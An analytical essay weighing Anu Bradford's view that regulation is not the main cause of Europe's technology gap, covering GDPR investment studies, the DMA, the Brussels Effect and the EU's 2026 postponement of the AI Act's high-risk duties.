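Privacy is a real benefit, but calling it social innovation does not answer the critics' question. Someone could reasonably accept fewer apps in return for more privacy and judge the GDPR worthwhile. But the gain in privacy would not help explain why Europe has so few large technology companies, because companies cannot sell purely social benefits. And if every rule that achieves its purpose counts as innovation, a successful rule can never simply reduce innovation.

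How much privacy people gained also matters. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the GDPR to about 44 percent afterward, though part of that decline continued an earlier trend. Bradford concedes that, at worst, weak enforcement left companies bearing the costs without giving users the promised protection. She saw the $1.3 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 as a sign that enforcement was improving.

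The investment studies show that the GDPR involved some trade-off, even if Europeans think it was worth making. The size of that trade-off depends on how the law works in practice. CERRE recommends guidance with "safe harbours", meaning that a company that follows the guidance can be confident it complies with the law. That could reduce the uncertainty that worries investors without weakening privacy rights.

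### Antitrust and the DMA

Antitrust law is meant to encourage innovation by protecting competition, but economists have long disagreed about whether it does. Joseph Schumpeter argued that the prospect of monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate. Kenneth Arrow thought a monopolist had less reason to innovate, because it already profits from things as they are.

Petit, who co-wrote *The Constitution of Innovation*, and the economist David Teece defended the large platforms in a 2021 article. As Bradford summarizes it, they think market share is a poor measure of competition in technology, because the platforms keep entering one another's markets and no monopoly is safe. They warn against strict bans on "leveraging", or using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. For instance, if Google needs its existing users to challenge Amazon, such a ban could protect Amazon.

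James Bessen, who also worked on the survey of AI start-ups, takes the opposite view in his book *New Goliaths* (2022). He argues that newcomers regularly disrupted industries until the late 1990s, but a few "superstar firms" have since tightened their control of key technologies and made it harder for smaller companies to grow. OpenAI offers some support to both sides, since it was a young company that challenged Google, but with a large investment from Microsoft.

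If Petit and Teece are right, the DMA could mean that Europeans get fewer products or get them later, but that would not explain the lack of European competitors.

In a study commissioned by Amazon, the consultancy Oxera suggests that newcomers may invest less if they know that success will bring heavier regulation under the DMA. This seems a minor deterrent, since a company becomes a gatekeeper only after it has grown enormous. Strict merger control is a more serious concern, because many founders and investors hope to sell to a larger company.

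On the other side, de Streel, who co-wrote CERRE's paper, and Pierre Larouche argued in 2021 that the DMA could increase the diversity of innovation. Bradford thought in 2024 that it would take years to measure the law's effect.

### The AI Act

The early debate about the AI Act also relied on predictions. Some critics expected European users to get worse AI, because developers might have to retrain their systems on smaller sets of permitted data. The European Commission predicted that common rules would make investment less risky and that people would use AI more if they trusted it. The Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, companies have not yet operated under them.

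Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, takes a position close to Bradford's. It calls the cost of the rules "arguably a strategic down payment" on reducing Europe's dependence on American technology, provided the EU also reforms its capital markets. CERRE is more skeptical that strict rules will help European companies compete, and warns that leading in regulation does not automatically produce a strong industry.

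### How much of the gap could the GDPR explain?

The GDPR studies measure the effect of one law over a short period, but the technology gap developed over decades, so the studies cannot show how much of the gap regulation caused. A rough calculation can still give a sense of scale. Over the past decade, annual venture capital investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

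If the GDPR had reduced investment in Europe by 26 percent throughout that decade, investment without the law would have been about 0.27 percent of GDP. That would have closed only about a seventh of the gap with the United States.

The assumption may overstate the cost, because the 26 percent figure counts deals in the first year and the effect may have faded. But the calculation leaves out every other digital law, including the older privacy and copyright rules that Zarsky and Chander blamed. It also leaves out effects that build up over time. A start-up that failed to raise money in 2018 could not train engineers, buy other start-ups or produce founders who invest in later ones.

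## Does her argument count against delaying the AI Act?

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Bradford's work suggests two objections. If regulation is not the main cause of Europe's technology gap, postponing it will do little to close the gap. And if strict EU rules tend to become global standards, as she argues in *The Brussels Effect*, a delay could reduce the EU's influence abroad.

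Her diagnosis is a good argument against expecting the delay to produce European AI companies. It is a weaker argument against the EU's official reason for the delay, that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply.

### What the EU postponed

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Companies that provide high-risk systems for uses such as hiring originally had until August 2, 2026 to comply. They were supposed to have technical standards by then, which turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific tests. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reported that the standards were still drafts and that several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the law.

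In July 2025 the chief executives of 44 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, became the first EU leader to call for a pause. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López Águeda, wanted to streamline the law but opposed a full rollback.

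The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025. Under the proposal, duties for uses such as hiring would begin six months after the standards were ready or on December 2, 2027, whichever came first, as MacCarthy and Propp (2025) explain in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*. The final law dropped the link to the standards and kept the latest dates. The European Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, and national governments did so on June 29. The Official Journal published it on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

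The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left several important duties in place and added two bans:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bans on especially harmful uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content: new systems | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
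| Marking AI-generated content: systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

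For some systems, the delay amounts to an exemption. If a company lawfully sells a hiring system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that system afterward without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar rule, but the later date lets products from another 16 months qualify. Most AI companies update their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

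### Would a delay help Europe catch up?

In May 2026, Bradford predicted that even dismantling the AI Act would not lead to large numbers of European AI companies within five years. Founders would still face the four problems she blames for the gap. She made the prediction in *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, an episode of Europe Inside Out, a podcast from the think tank Carnegie Europe.

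MacCarthy and Propp, who teach law or technology policy at Georgetown, also think the EU may have chosen the wrong remedy. They question whether digital rules affect European companies' decisions to enter or expand in the AI market. They think Europe is so far behind in cloud computing and large language models that a quick regulatory fix is unlikely to be enough. They would rather the EU copy American industrial policy, including subsidies, tax credits and priority access to energy for data centers.

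The prediction is plausible because the high-risk duties have never applied, though the expectation of them may have discouraged some investment. But a delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't close the technology gap.

If the duties began before the standards were ready, a small Spanish company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to guess which tests would satisfy regulators. It might pay lawyers and engineers to prepare, then pay them again when the standards arrived. A large American competitor could absorb that cost more easily. EU legislators gave much the same reason for the delay, saying that keeping the original date without standards and national authorities in place risked a significant increase in costs.

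Bradford argued in a 2025 *New York Times* essay that enforcing the AI Act would help European companies, because foreign competitors would have to obey the same rules. Postponement relaxes the rules for both, so her argument is not a strong one against delay. Holding both to the same rules also doesn't make compliance more affordable for small companies.

These costs matter more given her own strategy for European AI. On the podcast she said that Europe had focused too much on building models and should concentrate on applying AI in its strong industries. But the high-risk duties fall mainly on applications, including medical devices and hiring software. If Europe's best opportunities are in applications, badly prepared rules could do more damage there than to an attempt to build a European ChatGPT.

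Supporters of delay can also point out that rules are easier to change than capital markets. The EU took about eight months to turn the Omnibus proposal into law, but it has been trying to integrate its capital markets since 2015. That is a good reason to change the timetable first, provided governments don't treat this as a substitute for the harder reforms.

The delay also means that job applicants and borrowers will wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protections against biased or unreliable systems. Legislators said they wanted to reduce the burden on companies without reducing protection, but people will be less protected during those months.

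Postponement can also prolong uncertainty. Companies that prepared for August 2026 had no legal guarantee of extra time until the last week of July. They may now regret spending the money early, and others may expect a second extension if the standards are late again. The fixed dates in the final law are better in this respect than the Commission's flexible ones because companies know which day to plan for.

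### Waiting for European AI companies

The 44 chief executives asked for a two-year postponement. Kristersson objected to the lack of common standards, and the Commission tied its flexible dates to those standards. None of them proposed suspending the AI Act until European companies have frontier models that can compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be very different from a fixed postponement.

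Bradford's diagnosis counts heavily against delaying the AI Act until a European company catches up with OpenAI. If other problems prevent Europe from building such a company, suspending the Act would not solve them, and the wait might never end. The EU can finish a set of technical standards, but it cannot decide when a company will catch up. The condition would also poorly match the postponed duties, which mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit rather than the development of frontier models.

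### How European rules spread

Bradford introduced the term "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and developed it in her 2020 book. She argues that the EU can set global standards without persuading other governments to sign a treaty, if five conditions hold.

The EU needs a large market that companies don't want to lose. It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise and power to enforce its rules. It must choose strict standards, because a company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell in more lenient countries. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers meet this condition because a company cannot take them out of Europe, whereas a bank might move its money abroad to avoid a tax. Finally, one global version of the product must be cheaper than a separate European one. Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) describe how Bradford applies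 these last two conditions to digital products.

European rules can spread through companies or through governments, a distinction that the Centre for European Reform also draws in *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because that is simpler than running different systems. In the *New York Times* essay, reprinted in *The Salt Lake Tribune* (*Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, 2025), Bradford wrote that Apple and Microsoft broadly use the GDPR as their global privacy standard. Governments may also copy EU laws, and she noted that South Korea had passed its own version of the AI Act.

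The delay affects companies and governments differently. A company has little reason to change its products worldwide before the EU duties apply. A government can copy a law as soon as it can read the text, and South Korea did so before the EU's high-risk duties had begun. Other governments may now hesitate to copy rules that the EU has postponed, and they will have to wait longer to learn how well those rules work.

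### One model for the world, or a later one for Europe?

Training a leading AI model is expensive, so a developer would rather not train a separate one for Europe. If an EU rule affects training, for instance by requiring documentation of the training data, the developer may find it easiest to comply once for its global model.

But a developer can meet many other requirements by changing only the European product. It can add warnings, keep more records or require a person to approve each decision, all without retraining the model. Some of the postponed high-risk duties, such as human oversight, are of this kind. Others, including checks for bias in the training data, are harder to confine to one region.

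A developer can also release its product later in Europe, or not at all. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its redesigned assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software release. Europeans would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Apple blamed the DMA, not the AI Act. The dispute was about how rival assistants could work with Apple's devices.

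Apple offered to build a special version for the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026). The Commission did not accept Apple's proposals. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that Apple had failed to find a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

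Whichever side was right, this was not the Brussels Effect. Apple cared enough about the European market to propose a separate version, but it launched the assistant in the United States without waiting for the EU's approval. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, were also available to Americans but largely unavailable in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). It is unclear which law, if any, held back each of those products.

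The rules for general-purpose models provide better evidence for the Brussels Effect. Bradford pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI, and suggested that this could help them streamline their policies worldwide. Meta objected to the EU's approach. Signing a code does not show that a company changed its products outside Europe, but these rules concern the models themselves, and making separate versions for each region is expensive. The EU did not postpone these rules, so the delay leaves in place the part of the AI Act that seems most likely to affect companies' global behavior.

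### How strong is the Brussels Effect?

Bradford's next book, *Digital Empires*, describes an American model of regulation driven by markets, a Chinese model driven by the state and a European model driven by rights. She predicted that the European model would probably become the main alternative to China's.

Julie Cohen, whose work on privacy Bradford cites, praised the book's breadth in her review, *Who's Rulin' Who?* (2024), but thought it exaggerated Europe's reach. She distinguished physical products from online services. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple adopted USB-C worldwide because making two kinds of phone would have been wasteful. Online services are much cheaper to divide by region, and she noted that gatekeepers were making the changes the DMA required only for European users.

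She also argued that the GDPR had not meaningfully changed how privacy policies worked for people outside Europe. This appears to contradict Bradford's example of Apple and Microsoft. She and Bradford could both be partly right, because a company can use one privacy framework everywhere and still collect more data where the law allows it. But if companies copy the GDPR's procedures without its limits on data collection, the Brussels Effect does much less for the people it is supposed to protect.

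Cohen was similarly skeptical about governments copying EU law. Bradford treats California's privacy law as an example of European influence. Cohen replied that the law requires people to opt out of data sharing and gives them no enforceable right to limit data collection.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reached a related conclusion in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, his 2025 review of *Digital Empires* and two other books. He predicted that rivalry between the United States and China would restrict global agreement to less important questions, and he did not think this agreement would show European dominance. He acknowledged that Colorado's 2024 AI law resembled the AI Act in setting duties according to risk, but a few similar laws are compatible with modest convergence.

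AI may weaken Europe's influence further. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that many governments now want their own models, trained on their own languages under their own data rules. They have more reason to write their own laws than they did when a few American platforms dominated. Mok still thinks the size of the European market gives the EU some influence.

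If these critics are right, the EU loses less influence by delaying the Act than the theory suggests, because it had less to begin with. Some people would also welcome the loss. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that EU-style rules raise costs for companies in poorer countries and make it harder for them to compete with Western companies.

A delay might even protect the EU's reputation as a regulator. The Centre for European Reform warned that if the Brussels Effect fades in technology, legislators will be at fault for relying on it too confidently and neglecting the quality of their laws. Enforcing the high-risk duties without standards or national authorities would have given other governments a poor example to copy. But this defense of the delay holds only if the EU uses the extra time to finish the standards.

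### Has Bradford changed her mind?

Bradford has not changed her view of what caused the technology gap. In April 2025 she published *Europe Could Lose What Makes it Great* in *Foreign Affairs*, with R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone. In her *New York Times* essay that August, she urged Europe to hold its ground on AI and wrote that the Brussels Effect "could at least partly hold" for the technology. She described Europe as "adamant" that the AI Act was not up for negotiation, but three months later the Commission proposed to postpone much of it.

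She responded to the Omnibus by saying that Europe was "moving away from the high water mark of regulation", whether people called it simplification or deregulation. By May 2026 she was open to simplifying the rules but still rejected deregulation as a way to make Europe more competitive. Her position is compatible with a short delay to finish the standards, although she did not endorse one.

Her view has changed more on how secure Europe's regulatory power is. She said on the podcast that when she wrote her two books, she had not foreseen how far politics might erode the EU's freedom to regulate. The Trump administration had linked European technology rules to tariffs and security guarantees. A large market and capable regulators may not be enough to sustain Europe's regulatory power if it could lose military protection by enforcing a rule.

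Bradford wants the EU to use its market as leverage. In *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (2026), a debate with Barkin about Europe's dependence on both countries, she pointed out that many American technology giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue in the EU. She argued that earlier concessions had only taught Washington that bullying works.

That argument would count against the delay if the EU had granted it to satisfy Washington. MacCarthy and Propp think domestic worries about innovation were the more important cause. They note that the Omnibus did not change the DMA or the Digital Services Act, the laws the Trump administration was most likely to target, and that the Commission opened new investigations into American companies around the same time. European companies and governments had also asked for a pause. The Trump administration could still take the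 delay as a sign that pressure works, whatever the EU's reasons.
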